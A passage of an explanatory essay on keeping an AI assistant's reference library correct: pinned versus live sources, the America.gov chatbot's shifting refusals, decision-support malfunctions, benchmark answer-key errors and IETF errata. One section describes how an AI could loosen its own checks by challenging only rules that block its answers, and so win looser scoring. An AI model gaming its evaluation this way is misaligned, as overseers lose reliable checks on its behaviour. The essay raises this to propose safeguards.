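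The study measured what people intended to do after reading one text, not whether they later vaccinated their children, and it tested a web page rather than a chatbot. Still, participants read the statement only once, on a survey site, whereas a chatbot that follows the CDC would repeat it to everyone who asked. Böhm's team recommends that health authorities document significant changes openly and test them on readers first.

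A bad revision can complicate the choice of publisher, because people who trust the CDC less as a result may discount even its correct entries, including those the hospital's assistant cites.

### Which federal vaccine schedule?

A change to the childhood vaccine schedule has wider effects than a change to the autism page, because the schedule affects insurance coverage and state law as well as advising readers. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunisations it recommended for children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, kept a broader schedule of its own.

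On 16 March, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the cut. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy also set aside votes by the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, including votes to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B shots for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. Kennedy had replaced all 17 of the committee's members. Murphy found that the new membership broke a law requiring balance on such panels, and he barred 13 appointees from serving. The administration appealed only the ruling on the appointees, so the cut remains blocked.

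President Trump responded with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and asked parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, examined the latest order in August. The order would route federal recommendations through a new task force. KFF expected no immediate or sweeping effect, partly because courts had blocked similar moves and partly because more and more states were separating their policies from federal recommendations.

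Those states are replacing a dynamic reference, which takes work. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of states sue over the cut because they had plausibly argued that it could raise their healthcare costs and force them to adjust their laws. The administration has again asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul*.

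The instruction "follow the federal schedule" was incomplete for an AI system in 2026, because the schedule could have meant the CDC's web page, the committee's last valid vote, the president's order or whatever the court's ruling left in force. A system that follows a publisher needs a rule for deciding which document counts, and a person to notice when a court ruling changes which one does.

A publisher can also stop issuing updates. The advisory committee did not meet between Murphy's ruling and early October, when Raymond reported that it had cancelled two meetings and would probably cancel a third. The administration complained that the committee lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. If a committee stops issuing recommendations, a system that follows it becomes outdated just as a pinned one does, but its operators may believe that it is up to date.

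### America.gov and the filter on answers

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about government and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, quotes the site's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". This is the first way of binding described earlier, with official sources from the whole federal government as the reference library.

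The official sources sometimes contradicted the president. When Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot replied that federal sources did not show enough fraud to change the outcome. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that the chatbot also said the Constitution bars Trump from a third term and that federal climate pages attribute recent warming largely to human emissions.

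The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about 2020, it said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. The next day it told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that it did not comment on past elections. But it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

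AFP could not establish whether the administration had altered the chatbot's settings, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The White House did not address the question, but said it would keep updating America.gov to provide the most accurate and reliable federal information.

Other explanations are possible. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that on the morning of 30 September some colleagues got an answer and others got a refusal, and that the original answers had returned by the time the article appeared. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that the model may treat such questions as borderline too political, so chance determines whether it answers. The two underlying models may also differ, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury,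 who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that it might be chance but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The public can't check because the chatbot's instructions are secret.

Whatever the cause, the federal records on the 2020 election were the same on both days, and only the filter between those records and the public behaved differently. In the case of the CDC page, the source itself changed, and a chatbot that relayed its sources accurately would have passed on the new text. Control over either the sources or the filter is therefore enough to keep a correct answer from the user.

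An altered source and a changed filter also have to be detected differently. Comparing today's library with a saved copy exposes an altered source, but would have found nothing wrong at America.gov. Checking each answer against the library does not help there either, because a refusal contains no false statement for the verifier to reject. To detect a changed filter, somebody has to ask the same questions repeatedly and record the refusals. If a chatbot refuses a borderline question one time in five by chance, a single refusal is weak evidence of a change, but ten refusals in ten attempts would happen about once in ten million such series. The attempts have to be more than two hours apart, or the tester may be counting one stored answer ten times.

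Both powers matter for health questions. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found some answers right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. The hospital is in a similar position if it pins its own library but rents the model from a supplier, because the supplier can change the filter without changing any entries in the library.

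### Middle courses

A *waiting period* is the simplest compromise. The system follows the publisher but adopts each update only after, say, 90 days. The court blocked the January schedule cut after 70 days, so a 90-day wait would have avoided it. With a 30-day wait, the system would have used the cut for 40 days. But waiting alone would not have helped with the autism page, because scientists objected within a day and the publisher kept the text anyway. Somebody has to read the objections during the waiting period and have the power to reject the update.

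The delay also holds back good updates. If the publisher discovers that drug D damages kidneys, 90 days is far too long to wait. One could adopt warnings at once and delay only the changes that permit more, but a bad revision can easily look cautious, such as one that recommends fewer vaccines.

Another approach is to adopt a change only when *several publishers agree*. Comparing the CDC's recommendations with those of the American Academy of Pediatrics would have revealed the schedule cut immediately. The comparison would have been much less useful to a hospital in the years when the two bodies coordinated their schedules, and publishers who rely on the same trials can all make the same mistake.

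Requiring two of three publishers to agree need not be slow. Suppose each publisher takes a year on average to act on a new trial, with independent and exponentially distributed delays. The second of the three then acts after ten months on average, sooner than the one-year average for any single publisher chosen in advance. If there are only two publishers and both must agree, the average wait is 18 months, and either can block a good revision by doing nothing. The main obstacle is often finding three publishers that cover the same entry in comparable terms. Someone must also judge whether "two tablets" and "up to 20 mg" amount to the same advice.

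An *expiry date* keeps the pinned version in use for a limited time. Enforced review dates do this for single entries, and Nolla's twelve-month agreement with Utah does it for a whole system. The hospital will have to staff the renewals, and patients get no automated answer from an expired entry until it is renewed. Busy reviewers may also extend the date without reading anything. Renewal should not automatically load the publisher's current text, and the reviewer needs the option of renewing the old version. With automatic loading, a library that expired in February 2026 would have picked up the schedule cut in the weeks before the court blocked it.

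The remaining option is to *show users that authorities disagree*. This is honest, and the hospital no longer has to choose a publisher. But it leaves the choice to users, who are less able to make it, and it can suggest an even split where the evidence is lopsided. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that 52% of survey respondents felt closer to the CDC's old statement on autism and 30% to the new one. An assistant that showed both statements without comment could well raise the same doubts that Böhm's team measured. Böhm advises accompanying any uncertainty with the overall state of the research and a clear recommendation, so somebody would still have to decide what the assistant should recommend. An AI that renews prescriptions can't use this option, because it has to issue one dose or none.

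### Three years, pinned and following

To compare fixing one version with following the latest, suppose a library has 1,000 entries, all correct on the first day. They go out of date at the rate of the Spanish recommendations, so 80 become outdated in the first year, 63 in the second and 44 in the third. The publisher correctly revises each entry one year after it becomes outdated. On an average day, five of the publisher's entries contain a bad revision, and the publisher withdraws each bad revision after six months. The figure of five is invented, since nobody seems to have measured it.

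One wrong entry in use for one year counts as one *entry-year*. In the pinned library, the first 80 failures stay wrong for two and a half years on average, the next 63 for one and a half years, and the last 44 for half a year, which makes 317 entry-years. In the following library, the 143 failures from the first two years each stay wrong for one year and the last 44 for half a year, which makes 165. Bad revisions add five entry-years annually, or 15 over the three years.

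The table adds two of the middle courses. In both, a reviewer checks the changes and stops four out of five bad revisions. One follows the publisher after a 90-day wait. The other uses a pinned version that expires every year, when the reviewer adopts the publisher's latest edition without the revisions they reject. The last column assumes that a bad revision does ten times as much harm per year as an ordinary outdated entry.

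| | Outdated entry-years | Bad-revision entry-years | Total, equal harm | Total, bad revisions count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pinned for three years** | 317 | 0 | 317 | 317 |
| **Following at once** | 165 | 15 | 180 | 315 |
| **Following after 90 days, with a reviewer** | 199 | 3 | 202 | 229 |
| **Pinned, renewed yearly with a reviewer** | 237 | 2 | 239 | 257 |

If all errors do equal harm, following at once is clearly best. Pinning would be better only if about 50 of the publisher's entries contained bad revisions on an average day, ten times the assumed number. If a bad revision does ten times the harm of an outdated entry, pinning and following at once do almost equally well. Ten is not an extreme ratio, because most outdated entries only deprive the patient of a slightly better option, while a deliberate bad revision can withdraw a vaccine. The waiting period with a reviewer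 becomes better than following at once when a bad revision does about three times the harm of an outdated entry, but the reviewer has to check about 170 changes over the three years.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the publisher corrects outdated entries. If corrections take three years or more, as they do at many guideline bodies, a hospital that follows the latest version gets the bad revisions but no repairs within the period, so pinning is better. Bad revisions also may not arrive at a steady five at a time, so the worst case can be worse than the averages suggest. The January cut removed six immunisations from the schedule in one day, and a single new appointee at the top of an agency can change hundreds of entries in a month. A hospital that follows its publisher should therefore limit how many entries can change automatically in a week, and save the last version it trusted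 so that it can go back.

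## Finding entries that have become wrong

Going back to a trusted version helps only if somebody notices that the current one is wrong. With review dates, every entry eventually gets checked, but an entry can become wrong the week after its review. Between reviews, a maintainer can watch five signals, each of which misses some errors.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
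| **New publications** | A trial or guideline that overtakes an entry | Changes that nobody publishes, such as a new drug code |
| **Incident reports** | An entry that has visibly hurt someone | Harm that looks like the patient's disease |
| **Users' overrides** | An entry that doctors no longer accept | Wrong entries that doctors trust, and systems with no doctor |
| **Rising rule violations** | A growing mismatch between rule and behaviour | Which of the two is at fault |
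| **Disagreement from a capable AI** | Errors of any age, often with a reason attached | Errors that the AI shares |

### Watching the literature

Searching for new studies takes a lot of reading. The Spanish team's exhaustive search found about 570 references for each one that could trigger an update. NICE limits the work by first deciding whether a guideline needs an update. Information specialists search for new studies, analysts compare the results with the existing recommendations, and clinicians who know the topic give an opinion. NICE can also start a check early if a large trial's results come out, the medicines regulator issues a safety warning or a doctor writes in with a concern. After the check, NICE leaves the guideline alone, withdraws it or schedules an update. For an update, a committee must then write the new text.

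A *living guideline*, like those that NICE ran for COVID-19, avoids most of that wait because the search never stops and the committee stays in place. This is expensive, so it makes most sense for important questions where the evidence is weak and new trials are on the way. COVID-19 treatments met all three conditions. Australia's national COVID-19 taskforce published updates weekly in 2020, and NICE took 29 days on average to fix a problem.

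The speed also depends on how much evidence a committee wants. On 16 June 2020, British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, had cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third. The National Health Service adopted it the same day. The World Health Organization recommended it in a living guideline on 2 September, 78 days later, when a pooled analysis of seven trials appeared. Doctors could act on the announcement in the meantime, while an assistant bound to the WHO's text would have had to wait for the recommendation.

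### Rules that failed unnoticed

A hospital that follows the journals closely can still have a rule that no longer works. Many hospitals use *clinical decision support*, software that compares patients' records with encoded rules and alerts doctors. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In each case the medical advice was still sound, but the software had stopped applying it properly.

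One rule reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. Alerts then dwindled as patients with the new code replaced those with the old one. Wright found the fault by luck in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration, and staff fixed it the next day. The team estimated that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear, 29% of the number expected.

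The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. Someone, possibly meaning to edit a different rule, had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without filling in any values. The rule became impossible to satisfy, and about 177,000 alerts never appeared. Somebody later removed the conditions, but staff had recorded neither edit in their manual log. An automatic log had a bug, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had required.

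The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. In one, after a software upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed alerts recommending a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the other, a separate drug classification service restarted with a fault and stopped recognising antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin. For 19 days, doctors received suggestions to prescribe antiplatelet drugs to heart patients already taking them.

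People notice an unwanted alert much more readily than a missing one. In the team's survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 27 had experienced malfunctions. Twenty-four had learned of problems from users' reports, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The sample was small and not representative, but it suggests that nobody would complain if our hospital's library lost its warning about drug D and kidney disease, because nobody would see anything wrong.

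Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues looked for the same problem at a hospital in Oregon (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). They examined 226 rules over five years and found 21 odd patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had harmless explanations, and the team could not classify the other nine. Neither staff nor users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One was a flu vaccination reminder that staff switched off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch back on. At the rate the team found, a hospital with 200 rules should expect at least one malfunction a year.

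The team also tried *control charts*, which signal when a count strays too far from its usual range, for instance by more than three standard deviations. Among the rules the charts could handle, they caught 18 of the 19 anomalies that an expert had identified by eye, but they also flagged 44 rules that the expert considered normal. These results measure agreement with the expert, which is not quite the same as finding real malfunctions. The method didn't work for another 72 rules, whose counts varied too much.

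Later studies suggest that these failures are common. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including outdated codes, faulty upgrades and errors in moving rules between computers. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine cases involving the route by which a drug enters the body. Some rules produced false alerts and others failed to alert when they should have. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which hardly any of the drug reaches the bloodstream, as with many creams.

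An AI system bound to encoded rules has the same weakness. The hospital can guard against it by creating a few fictional patient records for each rule, some that should trigger the rule and some that should not, and running them through the system every night. These tests would have exposed the amiodarone fault as soon as one of the records included the new code.

### What overrides and violations can show

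A doctor who overrides an alert may have found a bad rule or may be tired of alerts. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* explains that clinicians who receive too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore the relevant ones. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis flag and couldn't remember it ever catching a new case. The rule may have been poor, or it may have been flagging cases that a good doctor had already recognized.

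A sudden rise in overrides of one entry is more informative than a steadily high level, because something must have changed, though the change may not be medical. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and hospital policies among the causes of malfunctions and the resulting overrides. So the hospital should ask doctors for a short reason when they override an entry, and read the reasons before counting them.

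Rule violations are ambiguous for a more basic reason, which is that a violation shows only that an output and a rule disagree, not which one is wrong. Suppose 2% of the assistant's draft answers used to break the rule on drug D, and now 10% do. An update to the model may have made it less reliable. Or the manufacturer may have doubled the strength of the tablets, and the assistant, which can see the new strength in patients' records, now correctly recommends one tablet instead of two. The verifier's log would look the same in both cases.

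*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) gives the example of a hospital monitor that checks whether staff respond within a set time when a patient's blood oxygen falls. If violations become frequent, care may have got worse, or the ward's patients, staffing levels or sensors may differ from those the rule's author had in mind. The monitor's results alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

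The hospital can narrow the possibilities by asking the current assistant last year's questions. If the assistant breaks the rule more often than it did on the same questions last year, it has changed. If it doesn't, the new violations probably come from a change in the cases. Neither result shows whether the rule is correct. To find that out, someone has to consult evidence that the verifier doesn't use, such as the new label or patient outcomes.

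### When the answer key is wrong and the model is right

A capable AI can explain why it disagrees with an entry, and a reviewer can check the explanation. To collect disagreements, the hospital could ask a second copy of the model each question without giving it the library, then compare the answers. The best evidence on whether this works comes from tests of AI models, because a test's answer key is also a frozen reference.

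*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, checking their answers against solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several wrong. When the organisers consulted the experts, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions, and each time the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis later found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the organisers changed the answer key to accept each convention the agents had used.

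This is impressive, but it doesn't mean the hospital should believe every challenge. In a separate run without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible to solve. Checking only the disagreements also misses any mistake that Astra shares with an expert.

Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of 2,500 very hard questions, had much bigger problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described the test's answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. In April 2025 its co-publisher Scale AI announced that the makers had removed errors reported in a public bug bounty. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, then concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. When the makers assembled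 the exam, experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. The makers later ran their own check and found 18%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts separately examined each item's question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models each attempted the question eight times. Internal reviewers weighed the results and passed 668 items without changes. When an item looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the internal reviewers settled the final text. Another 1,143 items were corrected this way. The remaining 689 are uncertain, and the team published each with a note on the expertise needed to resolve it.

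Nearly three-quarters may be too high an estimate of the share of the exam's answers that were false, because some of the uncertain ones may be right and the team's list of faults includes formatting errors and flaws in the worked solutions. But the errors made a large difference to scores. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam overall, and 30 to 40 points on items whose original question or answer had been wrong. Models took part in the audit, so some of this gain may come from repairs that moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

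Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between the models' confidence and errors in the question or key. A hospital could therefore have reviewers check confident disagreements first. It shouldn't treat them as proof of an error, because Claude confidently defended the wrong fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment.

The exam's makers have since released their own refined edition, HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

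### Audit, then score

The physicists handled their disputes case by case. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, turned this kind of correction into a regular procedure, which they call *audit-then-score*. Their reference is a collection of claims from AI-written research reports. Each claim has a verdict (supported, contradicted or inconclusive) and a written rationale. The procedure has four steps:

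1. An AI fact-checker, the *challenger*, gives its own verdict on every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the reference, it has to submit evidence and a rationale.
3. An *auditor*, who may be a human expert or another AI, compares the new rationale with the existing one and accepts the challenge only if the new one is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the reference, and the challenger then receives its score against that version.

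In Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the researchers measured whether the reference was improving by hiding claims with known answers among the others. PhD-level specialists working alone in their own fields judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. When they then audited challenges from three successively stronger agents, their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. The researchers explain that an expert starting from scratch has to find and interpret all the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

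The experts' workload also fell, from 621 claims at the start to 361, 247 and 182 in the three audit rounds, which together took about a third of all expert time. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given nearly the same final accuracy (89.5%), but auditing only a quarter would have lowered it to 76.2%.

The first audit round shows how the experts dealt with good and bad challenges. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

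| Before the audit | Claims | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert wrong, agent right** | 40 | Expert corrected 32 |
| **Expert right, agent wrong** | 23 | Agent misled the expert on 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 16 | All 16 stayed wrong |
| **Both right** | 64 | All 64 stayed right |

The experts accepted 80% of the good corrections but also 17% of the bad ones. When the expert and the agent were both wrong, the audit did not help. A hospital would probably have the same problem with an entry whose source was in the model's training data, since the model may have learned the outdated dose.

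The gains may also be smaller for medical entries. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained errors that the researchers had planted, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a dose that was correct until last year.

### How many flags would reviewers receive?

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 entries and 100 of them are wrong, close to the average estimated earlier for a library reviewed every three years. An AI checks them all and flags 80% of the wrong entries and 10% of the correct ones.

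| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong entries** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Sound entries** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The reviewers receive 170 flags, of which 80 (47%) are justified. More than half are false alarms, even though the AI is right about nine in ten sound entries, because sound entries far outnumber wrong ones. Checking only the flagged entries still saves most of the work. At the Spanish team's rate of about five hours per recommendation, it takes 850 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole library.

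If the reviewers make no mistakes, 20 wrong entries remain. If they perform like the experts in DeepFact's first audit round, they correct 64 of the 80 flagged entries that are wrong and introduce errors into about 16 of the 90 that are sound. The library then has 52 wrong entries, so the review removes only about half of the errors. In this example, more careful reviewers would help more than a better AI, because an AI that caught every wrong entry would still leave 36 errors with the same reviewers and false alarms.

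The flags also become less useful as the library improves. If only 20 entries are wrong, the same AI produces 114 flags, of which 16 are justified. Reviewers who reject six flags out of seven may start rejecting them without reading them, much as doctors do with alerts. The hospital could raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more errors.

Running the same AI again will probably miss the same 20 wrong entries for the same reasons. A different model might catch some of them. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the 830 unflagged entries. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find two or three errors, and a much larger number would show that the AI is missing more than the hospital assumed.

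### Could an AI use challenges to loosen its own checks?

An AI can get better marks by changing the rules instead of its behaviour. Lanotte warns that a learner free to rewrite its own specification may eliminate violations by weakening the requirement. Under audit-then-score, the challenger can't rewrite the answer key on its own, but it is scored after its accepted challenges have changed the key. Training a model on that score would reward it for persuading auditors as well as for being right.

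The checks could become looser even if the AI never argued in bad faith. Suppose it challenges only the rules that block its answers. It will challenge the library's ceiling for drug D if the ceiling is too low, but not if it is too high, because then the AI's answers pass. Even if every accepted challenge were correct, the challenges would fix only the rules that are too strict and leave all the rules that are too loose in place.

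I think this is a good reason to control how challenges work, but not to ignore them, because without challenges the physics experts would have kept their wrong solutions. The AI should have to review every entry, including those that its answers already satisfy. A separate model that gains nothing from looser rules would be a better choice for this than the assistant. The existing rule should stay in force while reviewers consider a challenge. Alternatively, the system could pass the affected patients to a doctor. Whoever approves a change must also be separate from whoever proposed it.

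Huang and colleagues plan two further safeguards. A new challenger can trigger an audit only if it does better than the current reference on the hidden claims. Experts will also re-examine the reference once accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts, because many small revisions could gradually fit it to the habits of the challenger and the auditors. In our library of 1,000 entries, correcting the 80 justifiably flagged entries would trigger this review at the 51st change.

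The hospital could also test for loosening directly. It could pick some strict rules it has recently confirmed, have the AI argue against them, and slip those arguments in among the real challenges. If reviewers accept more than a very few of these arguments, the hospital should stop accepting changes from the AI until it knows why.

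## Correcting errors in a published standard

Once reviewers accept that an entry is wrong, the procedure for changing it has to be quick enough for typing errors without letting people remove rules they dislike. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published corrections to its documents since 2000 and has argued about how to do so for much of that time.

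The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series of documents called RFCs (originally "Requests for Comments"). By tradition, the text of an RFC never changes after publication, so any mistakes stay in it. To change a rule, the IETF publishes a new RFC that updates or replaces the old one. That process is far too slow for fixing one wrong word. *Errare humanum est* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2023) cites a median of 1,170 days from first draft to published standard in 2020. The IETF therefore lists corrections separately, as errata.

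### From report to erratum

*Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2026) explains that anyone can report an error in an RFC through a web form. The reporter enters the original text, a corrected text and the reasons for the change, and labels the error *editorial* or *technical*. Editorial errors are slips in things like spelling and grammar, while technical errors could lead somebody to build faulty software. A missing "not" looks like an editorial slip, but it reverses a requirement, for example by telling servers that they "must accept" a kind of message they must *not* accept. The person who reported a missing "not" in erratum 5595 labelled it technical.

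The report goes online with the status *Reported*, which means that nobody has checked it yet. Staff at the RFC Production Center, which edits and publishes the series, decide the reports that are clearly editorial. Technical reports go to the RFC's authors, the chairs of the working group that wrote it and the *area directors* for its subject. Each area director oversees a field such as security or routing, and they sit together on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). The authors give their opinion, but an area director is responsible for the decision, even after asking someone else to do the review. (Other bodies decide on RFCs that come from outside the IETF, such as research documents.)

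A report can receive one of three decisions. *Verified* means the correction is right and engineers should know about it. *Rejected* means the report is mistaken or asks for a change so large that it needs a new RFC. *Held for Document Update* means the RFC doesn't need the correction now, but whoever writes the next version should consider it. After the decision, the director can no longer edit the report. Russo and Mahoney (2025) explain in an earlier version of their document that this restriction protects the record from accidents and tampering, even if directors' passwords become widely known.

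### The test for an erratum

Directors use a two-part test from a steering group statement, IESG (2021), to decide whether a change is a correction or a revision. A correction must fix an error that was in the document on the day of publication, so changes based on new information, new capabilities or new thinking don't count. An erratum also may not "change what the community meant when it approved the RFC".

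A director can approve an erratum almost alone, whereas the RFC itself needed public discussion and broad agreement in the community. This is reasonable as long as the director only has to work out what the community decided. If errata could change the RFC's meaning, a director could overturn a decision made by hundreds of people.

Both parts are necessary. Suppose a working group chose an encryption method in 2005 that was already breakable, and nobody noticed until 2015. The error was there at publication, so it passes the first part. But the group meant to choose that method, so replacing it fails the second part and needs a new RFC. Russo and Mahoney call technical errata a "slippery slope" because people may be tempted to repair a bad design with an erratum. They admit that the line between an error in a document and an error in a design can be too vague to avoid hard choices.

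The IESG describes its rules as strong guidelines and allows for common sense. For example, a web link that worked at publication but has since broken is not strictly an erratum, but a director may verify the correction if the link is important enough. Hospitals have a similar problem when a drug's code changes, as amiodarone's did. Updating the code is strictly a revision, but a hospital could sensibly let one pharmacist do it, as long as the new code refers to exactly the same drug.

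### Some real reports

Erratum 524 concerns RFC 2026, which describes how the IETF makes standards. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, Bob Harvey reported in December 2002 that the document contained the words "These RFCs form the specification has been adopted as a BCP". Some words were evidently missing from the middle. The published sentence makes no sense, so nobody can have agreed to it, and restoring the words changed no decision. The erratum is classed as technical and marked Verified.

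Another erratum for the same document corrects a reference from BCP-11 to BCP-9. This error is harder to notice because a reader who followed the reference would have found a real document and had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

McQuistin and colleagues give examples of the other decisions. The reviewer rejected erratum 6323 because the original text was correct, and erratum 5814 because it proposed a significant change instead of reporting an error. The first reporter was mistaken, but the second may have had a good idea and should take it to the working group. Both errata are marked "Rejected", so a hospital that copies this system should also record the reason.

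Erratum 6278 reports an oversight in RFC 8610, which defines a notation for describing data. The oversight is real, but the solution isn't simple, so the erratum is on hold and the solution will have to be worked out in the next version.

### What 6,759 reports show

McQuistin, who was then at the University of Glasgow, and colleagues analysed every report filed from 2001 to 2022.

| Status | Reports | Share |
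|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | 2,871 | 42.5% |
| **Held for Document Update** | 2,050 | 30.3% |
| **Rejected** | 877 | 13.0% |
| **Reported, no decision yet** | 961 | 14.2% |

About half of the reports (3,471) were technical. Of the RFCs on the IETF's standards track, 32.7% had at least one report. That isn't quite an error rate, because some reports are wrong and many errors go unreported. The number of reports also depends on how many people read a document closely. The original 1981 standard for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, has 47, and RFCs that other IETF documents cite more often tend to have more (a correlation of 0.33). An RFC without errata may be free of errors or may have few readers, and the same is true of an entry in a hospital's library that nobody has complained about.

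People reported only 7.3% of the errors within 30 days of publication. The median delay was 987 days for editorial errors and 1,138 days, or just over three years, for technical ones. These figures are rough because some of the RFCs were decades old before the errata system existed, which lengthens the delays, and the slowest reports on recent RFCs had not yet arrived, which shortens them. Still, engineers could often have built equipment from an incorrect text for years before anyone reported the error.

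Reports then wait for a decision, and some of the 961 open reports were more than five years old. The number of unchecked reports was already growing in 2008, when the RFC Editor's *Report on RFC Errata* attributed the growth partly to an underestimate of how many would arrive and the difficulty of finding authors years after publication. Held reports can also wait a very long time. Only 40% of the 930 RFCs with held errata had since been updated or replaced by a new RFC.

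Most error reports came from outside the group that wrote the document. Between 2018 and 2022, 72.4% of reporters had sent fewer than five emails to the relevant working group before the RFC appeared. Authors tend to read what they meant to write, so a hospital should let nurses, patients and suppliers report errors too. The IETF depends heavily on a few enthusiasts for these reports. Two-thirds of reporters filed only one report, but one man, Alfred Hoenes, filed 1,124, a sixth of the total.

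McQuistin and colleagues also looked at ways of preventing errors. Discussion by people from many different fields made no measurable difference (a correlation of 0.006 with the number of errata). Specialist review looked more useful in a sample of 82 RFCs that use YANG, a language for describing the settings of network devices. Within two years of publication, 18 of the 38 RFCs without a review by YANG specialists had received an error report, compared with 11 of the 44 with one. The average number of technical errata was 0.63 without the review and 0.23 with it.

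Automatic checking of the YANG code gave a less clear result. The share of RFCs with a report fell from 41.7% before the IETF introduced the checker to 32.8% afterwards, but with so few documents the difference could easily be chance. The average number of technical errata, the kind such a checker would be expected to prevent, fell by about half. None of these comparisons was a controlled experiment, and the specialists may have chosen which documents to review. Still, the comparisons suggest that a hospital would do better to have one pharmacist check every dose than to send the library to all its departments for comments.

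### When the report is right and the fix is wrong

When the IESG announced its test in 2021, a participant who signed as Bob pointed out in *Updated IESG Statement "IESG Processing of RFC Errata for the IETF Stream"* that it did not cover reports that identify a real error but propose a bad correction. Such a correction could even make the text worse. Suppose the library lists two tablets of drug D, the committee approved one, and a nurse reports the error but proposes half a tablet. Marking the report "Verified" would endorse half a tablet, and marking it "Rejected" would suggest that two tablets was right.

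A verifier can edit the proposed text before accepting it, according to the RFC Editor's *How to Verify RFC Errata*. This works for the nurse's report because the committee's minutes contain the right dose. If the right text isn't clear, the director should hold the report under the 2021 statement. But directors also hold suggestions that merely improve the style, so engineers can't tell from the status whether a passage is clumsy or dangerously wrong. A hospital needs a separate status for an entry that is wrong and has no agreed replacement. The assistant should stop using any entry with that status and refer patients to a pharmacist.

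### Should the published text change?

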